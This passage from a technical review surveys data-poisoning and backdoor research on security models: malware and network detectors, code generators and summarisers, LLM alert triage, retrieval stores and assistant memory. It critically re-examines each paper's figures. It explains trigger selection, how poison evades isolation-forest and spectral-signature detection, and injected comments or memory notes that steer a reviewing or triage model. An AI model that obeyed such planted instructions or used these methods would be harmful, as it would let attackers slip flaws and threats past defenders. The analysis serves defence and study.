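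They then built a tool to add the trigger to real programs, and tried it on 100 harmless and 100 malicious ones. The tool failed on about a quarter to a third of the harmless programs, depending on the trigger, usually because the program was already larger than the trigger required. All the harmless programs it altered still behaved harmlessly in an isolated test environment, and two antivirus products gave them the same verdicts as before.

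The malware was harder to alter without breaking it. Before the changes, 93 of the 100 malicious programs behaved maliciously in the test environment. Afterwards, only 47 did with one trigger and 44 with the other. This would be a serious problem for someone who wanted to disguise a large collection of existing malware, but an author who needs just one working program could design it around the trigger from the start.

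### Rare patterns are easier to find

The earlier example worked because the combination was rare. If 20,000 files had shared it, half of them malicious, adding 200 harmless files would have raised the harmless share only from 50 to 50.5 per cent. But 200 unusual, nearly identical files are easier to find than 200 files that look like thousands of others.

Severi and colleagues measured both effects on the boosted trees, using 6,000 poisoned files and the 17 usable features. They searched for the poison with an isolation forest, a method that looks for records a few random splits can separate from the rest. With rare values, the attack success rate was 41 per cent, and the search found all 6,000 files. With a combination that real harmless files shared, the success rate fell to 17 per cent, but the search found only 204 of the poisoned files.

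The search worked against rare values only when it was limited to the 32 most influential features; with all 2,351, it found about 1 per cent of the poison. Even the successful search discarded 11,184 genuine harmless files along with the poison. Two of the same researchers and several others later proposed a defence based on clustering in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024).

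Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, examined this trade-off more closely. They kept the trigger's features fixed and varied their values. They tested boosted trees at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent on two sets of Windows files, from EMBER's 2018 and 2024 editions. They also compared randomly chosen carriers (the harmless files that receive the trigger) with carriers that were unusually similar to malware.

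Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate, followed by the share of the poison that an isolation forest found.

| Trigger values | 2018, random carriers | 2018, malware-like carriers | 2024, random carriers | 2024, malware-like carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarest values | 78% / 100% | 98% / 100% | 16% / 100% | 99% / 100% |
| High end of the normal range | 46% / 26% | 94% / 6% | 10% / 23% | 93% / 29% |
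| Values with little influence that occur together | 29% / 4% | 79% / 1% | 11% / 3% | 99% / 10% |
| Combination shared by harmless files | 47% / 0% | 87% / 0% | 7% / 1% | 72% / 3% |
| Values of a typical harmless file | 6% / 0% | 43% / 0% | 3% / 0% | 67% / 0% |

With random carriers, the rarest values were among the most successful triggers, but the isolation forest found every record poisoned with them. The hidden triggers succeeded less often, and on the 2024 files no trigger succeeded more than about 17 per cent of the time.

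Malware-like carriers made every trigger more effective. If a carrier already looks harmless, the detector can label it correctly without using the trigger. If it looks like malware, the detector needs other evidence for the "harmless" label, and the trigger provides it. With malware-like carriers, one of the better-hidden triggers did as well as the rarest values on the 2024 files, with a success rate of 99 per cent, and the isolation forest found only a tenth of its poison. An attacker who can choose the carriers well may therefore be able to stay hidden without losing much success.

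These results are less certain than the table suggests. Utomo and colleagues ran each test three times, and some of the success rates had standard deviations of nearly 20 percentage points. They changed numbers in a dataset, not the programs themselves, so they couldn't check whether modified programs would still run. The success rates also come from detectors trained on all of the poison. Filtering out a tenth of it would probably weaken the backdoor slightly, but the tables don't show by how much.

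### Triggers in network traffic

Each training record in a network monitor may summarise many connections, so an attacker can't simply edit a file. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023) adapted the attack to monitors that classify traffic from such summaries. In the main test, each record described the traffic of one computer on one port over 30 seconds. The data came from a university network and included traffic from Neris, a botnet (a group of computers under a criminal's control). The attacker could add connections but couldn't remove or change existing ones.

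The attack succeeded up to 70 per cent of the time against boosted trees with 0.1 per cent of the records poisoned, and reached 95 per cent with 1 per cent poisoned. The attacker didn't need to query the monitor to choose the features. On this dataset, choosing them with a decision tree trained on the attacker's own small sample of traffic worked better, on average, than using SHAP values from the real model.

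An isolation forest trained on clean traffic was almost useless for detecting the poisoned records, with an F1 score of at most 0.019 out of 1.

In another test, the attack was much less effective when the monitor used features produced by an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and restore data. The attack succeeded 6.6 per cent of the time at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, and 63 per cent of the time at a rate of 10 per cent. This version also needed a much larger trigger, which filled half of each poisoned block of 100 connections.

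The attacker must already control software on a computer whose traffic the monitor's owner treats as normal. The basic trigger was a series of connections copied from the malware's own traffic. Severi and colleagues kept the "harmless" labels on the poisoned records, but a real label source might recognise some of those connections and label the traffic malicious. They also tested smaller and artificially generated triggers that blend in better, but warn that some generated connections might be impossible on a real network.

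### Hiding a single piece of malware

An attacker may poison a model to protect only one program. Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues call this instance poisoning in *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers* (2020). They added the same extra sections to the chosen malware and to the harmless files most similar to it. These sections served as the trigger and didn't affect what the programs did. The files used as poison were all harmless and correctly labelled, so the attacker didn't need to control the source of the labels.

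They tested the attack on 23,400 pieces of malware, 100 from each of 234 families. The table shows the average share of the training set they had to poison to lower the detection rate to each level.

| Detection rate of the chosen malware | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| 20% or less | 6.3% | 5.2% |
| 0% | 8.7% | 7.5% |

According to the paper's abstract, the attack reduced detection from 99.23 per cent to 0 per cent, depending on the amount of poison. In the results, however, 99.23 per cent is how often a separate defence noticed the poisoning of a whole malware family. The results don't include the detection rate for the chosen malware before the attack.

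At the highest poisoning rates, overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Shapira and colleagues also checked that the detector still recognised other malware from the same family, but they tested only samples without the trigger. If other malware with the same trigger would also evade the detector, the attack is an ordinary backdoor with carriers chosen to suit one file.

This kind of backdoor also needs far more poisoned data than the other attacks. Shapira and colleagues estimate that complete success against a real detector would take a few million files. They suggest that an attacker could hide the trigger in a popular code library, so that other developers unknowingly include it in their programs. The programs carrying the trigger would then be more or less random, and random selection weakened the attack in their tests.

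### Are these attackers realistic?

A poisoning rate of 1 per cent means a million poisoned files for a company that trains on 100 million, and even 0.25 per cent means 250,000. The attacker would have to collect or write that many harmless programs, add the trigger to each, and get them all into the company's data.

The percentage may not be the right measure, though, because the poison's effect depends mainly on how many clean files resemble the poisoned ones. If almost none do, a few thousand poisoned files might be enough even in a very large dataset. None of these studies tested this by holding the number of poisoned files constant while increasing the size of the training set.

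A company that fine-tunes an existing detector on a recent batch of files is an easier target. *RAMP* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned detectors on 32,000 files, so poisoning 1 per cent of them required only 320 files. These detectors read a program's raw bytes, and the attacker knew nothing about their design but could see the score they gave any file.

Xin and colleagues made malware-like carriers instead of searching for them. They added bytes to harmless programs and used the detector's scores to adjust those bytes until it scored the programs as malicious. Then they added the trigger. At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, this raised the attack's average success rate against one detector, MalConv, from 5 per cent to between 65 and 73 per cent, depending on where they put the added bytes. In the paper's summary, they claim more than 90 per cent, well above these averages from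 five runs.

Against MalConvGCG, a later version of the detector, the average success rate rose only from 10 to 14 per cent, and success varied so much between runs that this gain could be due to chance. Success against MalConvGCG reached 99 per cent or more when Xin and colleagues combined their method with a trigger that other researchers had designed by repeatedly querying a detector. That trigger alone had already achieved 65 per cent, and Xin and colleagues do not report how much these results varied.

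The labels would probably have stayed correct. Xin and colleagues submitted 200 of the poisoned programs to VirusTotal, where about one in 100 reached the five-engine threshold for counting as malicious. When they built the added bytes from pieces of real malware instead, 97 per cent of the programs crossed that threshold, which would have spoiled the attack. They confirmed that the poisoned files still had a valid program structure but didn't run them. Severi and colleagues found that altered malware often stops working.

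The attack took about 1,000 queries to adjust one program, so preparing 320 programs would take roughly 320,000. A company might notice so many queries from one customer. A detector that returned only "harmless" or "malicious" also would not give the attacker the scores this method needs.

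## Code review: models trained on public code

The malware studies did not establish whether an attacker needs to control a certain share of the training data or only a certain number of records. Researchers have tested this more directly on language models, which companies now use to write and check software. A backdoor makes a code generator, which continues or repairs a programmer's code, suggest code with a security flaw. It makes a vulnerability detector classify flawed code as safe, and it makes a code summariser, which explains changes to human reviewers, describe a harmful change as harmless.

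An attacker can easily deliver a trigger to a detector or a summariser by putting it in the harmful change they submit. A generator reads the victim's own file, so the attacker needs a trigger that the victim is likely to write anyway. Alternatively, the attacker can use a targeted attack without a trigger, which makes the generator suggest the flaw to anyone working on a certain task.

The models also differ in who labels their training data. People who publish code control a generator's labels and often write the descriptions that a summariser learns from. But somebody else usually decides whether code counts as flawed, so an attacker can't mislabel a detector's training data just by publishing code.

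### From a public repository to a training set

*Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker could poison CodeSearchNet, a public dataset of functions from popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, each paired with the description its programmer wrote. The attacker can propose a change to a popular project and hope that its maintainers accept it, or publish a new project and use fake accounts to make it look popular. Both methods take effort and may fail, so Wang and colleagues expect the share of poisoned examples to be very low. An attacker who distributed an altered copy of the whole dataset could choose that share, but most developers get their datasets from a few well-known institutions.

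A single project can supply many records. Half of the projects in the Java part of CodeSearchNet contribute at least 20 functions each.

The poisoned code also has to pass the dataset's quality checks. According to *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (Lee, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), it must compile and behave as it did before it was poisoned, and its trigger must be rare in ordinary code. Checking that a program builds and passes its tests therefore won't reveal this kind of poison.

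### Models that write code

Schuster, Song and colleagues showed in *You Autocomplete Me* (2021) that poisoned training files could make an autocompletion model suggest insecure options. Ghannoum and Ghafari note in *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models* (2025) that such an attack could target particular users or projects and leave suggestions for others largely unchanged.

The first attacks put flawed code openly in the training files, where a static analyser (a program that inspects code without running it) could find it. Later researchers tried to hide it. The TrojanPuzzle study, by Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, tested one attack that placed the flawed code in a file's documentation, and another that also left out the most suspicious parts, which the model learned to fill in. The CodeBreaker study of 2024 used a language model to rewrite flawed code so that it kept the flaw but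 escaped detection by both static analysers and language models.

Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, consider TrojanPuzzle hard to trigger and still detectable from the structure of its code, and they consider CodeBreaker stealthier. In their example of an attack, a programmer asks for help with a function that displays a web page. A clean model suggests the web framework's own method, while a poisoned one suggests a similar command that bypasses the framework's protection against malicious scripts. Both suggestions are valid code and fit the context, so a busy programmer could easily accept the unsafe one.

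Lee and colleagues measured how much poisoned data an attack on a code-repair model needs. They trained the model on 46,680 corrections to Java programs and tried to make it produce a specific faulty correction, containing an endless loop, whenever a trigger was present. With one type of trigger, 93 randomly chosen poisoned examples (0.2 per cent of the data) gave an average attack success rate of 58 per cent, but results varied widely across five runs, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. With 116 examples, only 23 more, the average was 98 per cent.

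However, the model had to learn only one fixed answer. A programmer would probably notice the same endless loop in unrelated functions. A useful attack would have to fit the flaw into code that otherwise did what the programmer wanted.

Research on realistic flaws covers only a few cases. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) compared eight backdoor attacks on code completion, but used just three vulnerabilities, all taken from the CodeBreaker study. Detection results also vary with the method and the attack. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) found serious limitations in common detection methods when the poison had no trigger. Yan and colleagues, however, report that a scan for flaws the defender has named in advance was more than 97 per cent accurate.

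### Models that look for flaws

For vulnerability detection, Lee and colleagues used CodeBERT, an openly available model already trained on code and ordinary text. They trained it further on Devign, a dataset with 21,854 training functions in C and C++, each labelled as flawed or safe. They poisoned the data by inserting a trigger into flawed functions and changing their labels to "safe". In the results below, the trigger was a statement that never runs, so it didn't change what the function did. They then added the trigger to flawed functions from the test set and counted how many the detector labelled safe.

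They chose the functions to poison either at random or with a scoring method that used a surrogate model to find the functions where the trigger most influenced the answer.

| Poisoned functions | Poisoning rate | Flawed functions passed, random choice | Flawed functions passed, scored choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 60.6% | 70.7% |
| 65 | 0.3% | 89.6% | 93.5% |
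| 109 | 0.5% | 92.9% | 97.3% |

The raw success rates exaggerate the effect of poisoning because the clean detector already passed 56.7 per cent of the flawed functions and caught 43.3 per cent. With 109 randomly chosen poisoned functions, the share caught fell to 7.1 per cent, so poisoning removed about 84 per cent of the detections. With 21 poisoned functions, it removed only 9 per cent of the detections, or 32 per cent if the attacker used the scoring method.

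The type of trigger also made a large difference. When the trigger was a changed function name, 21 randomly chosen poisoned examples raised the share of flawed functions that the model passed from 63 to 89 per cent, but they had no measurable effect when the trigger was a number rewritten in an equivalent form.

Poisoning changed the detector's accuracy on ordinary functions by no more than 0.6 percentage points. But the detector was only about 63 per cent accurate before poisoning, and a more accurate one might be harder or easier to poison. The attacker also had to get at least 21 flawed functions labelled "safe", which Lee and colleagues assume is possible. If a company labels code by whether its reviewers approved it, an attacker could do this by getting reviewers to approve flawed code. The attacker would also have to deceive any specialists who check each function again before training.

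Some research on code models uses "poisoned" more loosely. Ghannoum and Ghafari use the word for samples made by renaming variables or adding unused code until an existing model misjudges the program. Making such samples is evasion unless someone trains a model on them.

### Models that describe a change

A reviewer who relies on a summary may approve a code change without reading all of it. An attacker can poison a summariser by publishing functions that contain a trigger, with each function's description replaced by a chosen sentence. Wang and colleagues tested this on three open models (CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART) and counted an attack as successful only if the model produced the exact sentence.

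They first trained the models on 10,000 functions. With nine poisoned functions, a rate of 0.09 per cent, the attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time in all but one combination of model and trigger. They then fixed the number of poisoned functions at 20, a number that one project could plausibly supply, and increased the amount of clean data. The table gives the attack success rates for the two largest training sets, where the poisoning rates were 0.0067 and 0.0044 per cent.

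| Trigger | CodeT5, 300,000 functions | CodeT5+, 300,000 functions | CodeT5, 454,451 functions | CodeT5+, 454,451 functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical in every poisoned function | 82.9% | 61.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Varied by simple rules | 51.8% | 10.3% | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Written by a language model to suit each function | Under 2% | 49.4% | 0% | 0.02% |

An attack with less than 0.01 per cent of the data poisoned can therefore work well, but not reliably. PLBART never produced the attacker's sentence in the tests with 100,000 to 300,000 functions. According to the paper's abstract, poisoning 20 functions among 454,451 "successfully implants backdoors", yet the highest success rate at that size was 14.1 per cent. Some of the variation is also hard to explain by dataset size. With the trigger that followed simple rules, success against CodeT5 was about 10 per cent at 250,000 functions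 and 51.8 per cent at 300,000.

The training method made the attack easier. Wang and colleagues adjusted the model after every function, which small development teams may do to save memory. A developer with more memory can average the errors over a larger batch before each adjustment, which dilutes the influence of a poisoned function. In a separate test at a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent, the attack's average success rate fell from more than 80 per cent to less than 5 per cent when the batch grew from one function to 32. The larger batch also made two models' summaries slightly worse and ruined PLBART's.

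Cleaning the data with a widely used detector did not help. The detector, which is based on spectral signatures, looks for unusual patterns in a model's internal representation of each record. It found none of the 20 poisoned functions in a set of 300,000 and none of the eight in a set of 10,000.

The attacker's sentence was also much too crude for a real attack. In the paper's illustration, a function that reverses text is described as loading data from a disk. A reviewer who glanced at the code would see the mismatch. To deceive an attentive reviewer, the summary would have to describe most of the change correctly and leave out only the harmful part. These experiments did not test whether a model could learn to do that from 20 functions.

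### Share or number?

If an attack's success depended on the share of training records that were poisoned, developers could protect a model by collecting more clean data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch to test whether it does in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, the source of the 250-document figure.

The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. In the main runs, Souly and colleagues trained them on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common ratio among developers. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount, to vary the quantity of clean data without changing the model. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and each contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The team ran every combination three times,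 producing 72 models.

A poisoned document had about 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. Their share of the training text at the smallest and largest model sizes was:

- 600 million parameters: 420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035 per cent
- 13 billion parameters: 420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016 per cent

The attack worked about equally well at both sizes. If it had required a fixed share of the training data, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 poisoned documents. With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every size. Larger models may learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution.

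Fine-tuning gave a similar result. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to make GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German when a trigger was present. With 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 training examples alike, the attack success rate passed 80 per cent with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. In a second experiment, they trained Meta's Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data.

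They fitted a formula to the German-language results, in which n is the number of training examples and β the number of poisoned ones:

attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Under the formula, β has to rise by only about 17 per cent to keep the success rate at 80 per cent while n rises from 1,000 to 100,000. The formula is useful only for this trend. Its values for β, about 32 and 37, are well below the 50 to 90 examples in the experiment, and Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas would fit the data.

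The summariser results only partly fit this pattern. Nine poisoned functions among 10,000 were usually enough for the attack to work. At that rate, an attacker would need 270 among 300,000, but 20 achieved a success rate of 82.9 per cent in the best case. When the dataset grew by half, the same 20 achieved almost nothing. Twenty may have been close to the minimum, so that the extra clean data defeated the attack. Wang and colleagues didn't test this by trying 40 or 100 on the full dataset.

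Other training choices can matter more than the size of the dataset. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments, changing the learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the parameters, raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90. So a company can't treat 250, or any other number, as a safe limit for its own model.

### Would 250 documents plant a code flaw?

In the main experiment, the poisoned models produced gibberish after a trigger phrase and wrote normally without it. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They treated an increase of more than 50 as a success, and the models poisoned with 250 or 500 documents exceeded 200.

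The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during training. It is also easy for a model to learn, since any random text will do. To produce a subtle security flaw, a model has to recognise the right programming task and write working code with one insecure choice in it. The training data may also contain thousands of examples of programmers doing that task safely, whereas ordinary text contains nothing that contradicts a rule about an invented trigger phrase. Planting a code flaw could therefore take many more poisoned documents, or fewer if the task is rare enough that the attacker's examples outnumber the safe ones.

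The experiment with German text is a little closer to a code flaw, because the model still has to write sensibly after the trigger. But it isn't the same as choosing an insecure command in an otherwise correct program. Souly and colleagues did not test code flaws, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data.

They also did not show that a backdoor planted in the initial training would survive everything a supplier does afterwards. In a simulation of later safety training, 100 corrective examples reduced the success rate of the German-language backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo to less than 30 per cent. Those examples were German questions with English answers, which directly countered the backdoor. A supplier who didn't know about a backdoor would be unlikely to choose such suitable examples. But in the Llama experiments, continued fine-tuning on harmless data also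 eventually reduced a backdoor planted at the start almost to nothing. A company that deploys a model immediately after fine-tuning it on poisoned code gets neither benefit.

### Review products and instructions hidden in code

Wang and colleagues name one commercial review tool, Qodo Merge, which can describe proposed changes for reviewers. They also cite an audio company, Kuku FM, that finds such automatic descriptions "very useful" for checking whether code meets its requirements. These examples show why someone might want to poison a summariser, but they are not evidence that anyone has poisoned Qodo Merge. The study did not test that tool, only small models that the researchers fine-tuned themselves. Whether an outsider could poison a commercial tool depends on what its supplier trains it on, and whether that includes the code customers submit for review.

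An attacker can also influence a review tool without poisoning it, by using prompt injection. For example, a submitted change might include a comment with an instruction for the reviewing model to approve the code. The model has to be able to read the instruction, which may work on any model that follows it. A backdoor trigger can be a meaningless statement or an odd variable name, but it works as planned only on a model that has learned the attacker's rule. If an investigator resubmits the change without the suspicious text and the verdict changes, either attack could be the cause. Testing the original change on a clean version of the same model would be more informative.

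A code generator can suggest insecure code even if nobody has poisoned it. In *Beware EviLLM*, Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026) made ChatGPT supply flawed code, first by changing a user's saved instructions and then with a malicious browser extension. Neither attack changed the training data. In a small study of people with programming and security experience, 7 of 8 participants missed the flaws in the first attack and 10 of 13 missed them in the second. If reviewers miss such code and merge it into a public project, it can end up in the training data of a later model.

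## Alert triage by language models

Security teams use language models to sort alerts because they don't have time to read every alert themselves. *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes teams that receive thousands of alerts a day and have one to five minutes for each.

In one proposed system, software first converts alerts from network monitors, firewalls and employees' computers into a common format, keeping details such as internet addresses and program names. A language model in the cloud then classifies each alert by type of threat and passes it to a model on the company's own computers that is fine-tuned for that type. This second model lists the main evidence in three to five points and rates the risk as low, medium, high or critical. Response software can act on the result directly. A team could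 use the ratings to dismiss low-risk alerts automatically and escalate the rest to an analyst.

An intruder who wants a language model to dismiss an alert can corrupt the data used to fine-tune the model, the material it consults, or the log entry it is reading.

| What the attacker corrupts | Does the model change? | Which alerts are affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | Yes | Any that match what the model learned | Retrain or otherwise repair the model |
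| Reference documents or stored memory | No | Any for which the assistant retrieves the false text | Delete the false text |
| The log entry | No | That alert, and any the assistant reads with it | Judge those alerts again without the planted text |

Planting text in a log entry requires the least access, because intruders already write part of the log. In May 2026 Pandey and Bhujang reported testing such text on one small model, using artificial logs and no defences. They found that it succeeded 38 per cent of the time on average against summaries and 21 per cent against classifications.

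### A hundred false labels for one user

Fine-tuned triage models learn from alerts that someone has already labeled. Zhao and colleagues also have a language model write an explanation for each label, and they keep the steps that most support the label. If a label were false, this process would probably produce an argument for the wrong answer, and the triage model would learn that argument too.

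Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, tested the effects of false labels. They imagined a security team at an operator of critical infrastructure, where about 90 per cent of alerts need no investigation. The team replaces its language model with a fine-tuned version that scored higher on a benchmark, but somebody has poisoned the new version to dismiss every alert from a user called Alice.

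The experiment used 1,000 invented alerts about suspicious programs, 850 benign and 150 malicious. Each contained only a user's name, a short description and a label. The researchers also invented 200 malicious alerts from a user named Alice and labelled them all "benign". They added 100 of these to the original 1,000 and kept the other 100 for testing. Nine tenths of the combined set was used for training, with a poisoning rate of about 9 per cent.

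They fine-tuned two openly available models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 4 billion, to answer only "benign" or "malicious".

| Version of the model | Accuracy, Llama | Accuracy, Qwen | Alice's malicious alerts dismissed, Llama | Alice's malicious alerts dismissed, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 18.0% | 17.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on clean data | 96% | 86% | 20% | 71% |
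| Fine-tuned on poisoned data | 82.7% | 82.7% | 100% | 100% |

Both poisoned models dismissed all 100 of Alice's test alerts. Karlsen and Eilertsen call this a "perfect, reliable backdoor" and argue that the team would not notice it, because the poisoned models were about 4.5 times as accurate as the untuned ones.

### Would the team notice?

The untuned models are a poor baseline. An accuracy of 18 per cent on a two-answer question is much worse than guessing. These models evidently flagged almost everything, so any model that learned to answer "benign" most of the time would beat them. In the imagined scenario, the team's old model had already cut thousands of alerts to a few hundred while missing almost no real attacks. A poisoned model would have to look better than the old model to be worth adopting, and the experiment didn't test whether it would.

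Poisoning lowered the Llama model's accuracy by about 13 percentage points compared with clean fine-tuning, a drop that a team with its own clean fine-tuned version would probably notice. The Qwen model's accuracy fell by only about three points, or roughly four alerts in a test of 110, which could easily be chance. A team that downloads a finished model has no clean version to compare it with, but it could compare the model with a rule that dismisses every alert unread. On the original 1,000 alerts, that rule would be right 85 per cent of the time, slightly more often than either poisoned model.

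Poisoning accounts for only part of the 100 per cent dismissal rate. The clean Llama model already dismissed 20 per cent of Alice's malicious alerts, so poisoning added 80 percentage points. The clean Qwen model dismissed 71 per cent, so poisoning added only 29 points. Karlsen and Eilertsen suggest that Alice's alerts were inherently difficult for Qwen, but everyone else's may have been just as difficult for it.

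Suppose a model dismisses a share m of all malicious alerts, whichever user they come from, and raises no false alarms. Since 15 per cent of the original alerts were malicious, its accuracy would be

accuracy = 1 − 0.15m

If the models treated Alice like any other user, one would expect about 97 per cent for the clean Llama model, 89 per cent for the clean Qwen model and 85 per cent for the poisoned ones. The reported figures are close to these, at 96, 86 and 82.7 per cent.

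The exact scores suggest the same thing. A tenth of the 1,100 alerts is 110. Out of 110, 82.7 per cent is 91 and the untuned Qwen model's 17.3 per cent is 19. These add up to 110, as they would if the untuned model had flagged every alert in the test and both poisoned models had dismissed every one. This may be a coincidence, and the untuned Llama model's 18.0 per cent doesn't correspond to a whole number out of 110. Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report how many malicious alerts from other users the poisoned models caught, which would settle the question.

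The poisoned models could plausibly have dismissed every alert. About 90 of the roughly 225 malicious alerts in the poisoned training data were mislabelled. A model that made little use of the name would have learned from very similar alerts labelled "malicious" in some records and "benign" in others, alongside several hundred that really were benign.

If the models dismissed every alert, the result was an availability attack, and the team would soon notice that it was escalating nothing. If they dismissed only Alice's alerts, the backdoor was real, and the team could find it only by testing the models separately on malicious alerts from her account. In either case, the experiment shows that overall accuracy is a bad basis for accepting a triage model when most alerts are harmless.

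Karlsen and Eilertsen used artificial alerts that all had the same simple structure, and they acknowledge that real alerts are far more varied. The username was one of only two things their models could learn from, but it might have much less influence in an alert with dozens of fields.

Karlsen and Eilertsen also assumed that the attacker controls the fine-tuning, as a dishonest supplier would. When a team trains a model on its own closed alerts, its analysts assign the labels, so an outsider would have to get them to dismiss about 100 real attacks. That is close to the 50 to 90 examples that Souly and colleagues needed to poison GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it is a lot to get past analysts. An intruder might instead set off alerts that analysts correctly close as harmless, then exploit the pattern later. Karlsen and Eilertsen didn't test this kind of attack, known as a clean-label attack.

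### Poisoned reference documents

To save engineers' time, some security teams also have a language model search reports about new attacks for relevant passages and write the detection plan. According to *Operationalizing Cyber Threat Intelligence with GraphRAG* (2026), an engineer typically needs two to ten days to turn one good report into working detection rules. Anyone who can add a document to the collection the model searches may be able to change what it writes.

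Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, tested data poisoning on a system that classifies network connections. Its store held 2,000 descriptions of past connections, each labelled as harmless or as one of nine types of attack. For each new connection, the system retrieved the five most similar descriptions and gave them to a language model, which chose a label. The attacker copied descriptions of attacks into the store with the label "harmless". Because the descriptions were otherwise unchanged, the system was likely to retrieve them when a similar attack occurred.

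The table shows the average F1 score across the ten classes, for about 500 test connections and three repetitions. The defence ranks documents lower if their content resembles a class other than the one on their label.

| Poisoned documents, as a share of the store | F1 without the defence | F1 with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.270 | 0.274 |
| 1% | 0.265 | 0.270 |
| 5% | 0.242 | 0.241 |
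| 10% | 0.225 | 0.216 |
| 30% | 0.167 | 0.154 |

The attacker needed about 600 documents to cut the score by 38 per cent. In a separate run, one or two poisoned documents changed nothing, which Apurba and colleagues attribute to the clean documents retrieved alongside them. They found a similar effect with prompt injection. An instruction hidden in one retrieved document changed the label in at most 2.4 per cent of cases when the model also received four clean documents, but in 35 to 55 per cent when it received only the altered one.

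The defence did not help against heavier poisoning. Apurba and colleagues report that, at the highest poisoning rate, the defended system kept 57 per cent of its clean score, while the undefended system kept 62 per cent. Lowering the rank of suspicious documents can also push out useful ones.

The detector was weak even before the poisoning. XGBoost, a conventional classifier, scored 0.678 on the same connections without any language model. The F1 score also falls when the system mistakes one type of attack for another, so the drop doesn't show how many attacks the poisoned system classified as harmless.

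A single document can have much more influence in a store of general rules than in a store of connection descriptions, because a general rule can be relevant to many questions and a connection description is relevant mainly to similar traffic. In *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026), the system retrieved one false rule for roughly 85 per cent of prompts. That rule made up 1.6 per cent of the store, which implies only about 60 rules in total. The 85 per cent figure measures how often the model received the false rule, which it may not always have followed.

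Some systems organise their documents as a graph of linked facts. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang et al., 2025) found that existing poisoning attacks worked less well on these systems, but a new attack that falsified links shared by several questions succeeded up to 98 per cent of the time.

### False threat reports

Threat intelligence is information about attackers and their tools, much of it published openly to help other companies defend themselves. An attacker can publish a false report and wait for security teams to collect it.

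In *AuthRank*, Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) built a collection of about 300 excerpts from security companies' reports, news stories and encyclopaedia articles, then added a fictional blog post describing a web domain as harmless. In their scenario, the attacker owns the domain and publishes the post before using the domain in an attack. When asked about the domain, the assistant relied on the post and answered that it was benign.

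One post was enough because no other document mentioned the domain. In Apurba and colleagues' test, genuine records of similar traffic could outweigh a false one, but nobody has written about infrastructure that an attacker hasn't used yet. Analysts are also most likely to look up new threats.

Jia and colleagues' remedy gives each document a credibility score based on its age, its author's record and how well other documents in the collection support it. With the scores, the assistant answered that it didn't know whether the domain was dangerous. In five more tests, the attacker added ten false passages about a well-known hacking group. The assistant answered four questions correctly and declined to answer the fifth, for which it had retrieved only false passages. Jia and colleagues describe the tests as illustrative and give no results for these five questions without the scores.

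Like the false post, a genuine first report of a new threat has no supporting documents, so the method would give a low score to an unknown researcher who discovers an attack. The tests didn't measure this drawback. The attacker in the tests also didn't try to raise the false post's score, for example by impersonating a respected author.

Human reviewers may not be much better at spotting false reports. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) cites a small earlier study in which ten professional threat hunters were as likely to believe fake reports as authentic ones.

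If an analyst closes a real alert because the assistant classified the domain as harmless, the false label may end up in the data used for later fine-tuning. None of these studies traced an attack to that stage.

### False memories

Many assistants keep notes between conversations, often called memory, on things such as a user's preferences or the state of a task. An attacker who can trick the assistant into writing a false note doesn't need access to the notes. For example, a false note that an address belonged to an approved security exercise could lead an assistant to dismiss later alerts about it.

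In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested six general-purpose models. They hid instructions in ordinary documents, such as news articles, legal filings and code, and asked each model to process the documents. An attack succeeded only if the model stored a false note, retrieved it in a later conversation and acted on it. The researchers measured each step separately.

The table covers notes meant to change how an assistant uses its tools. These resemble triage more than notes meant to change its opinions do. The last two columns cover later tasks related to the note.

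| Model | Stored, when the model writes its own notes | Stored, when separate software writes them | Retrieved later | Acted on once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
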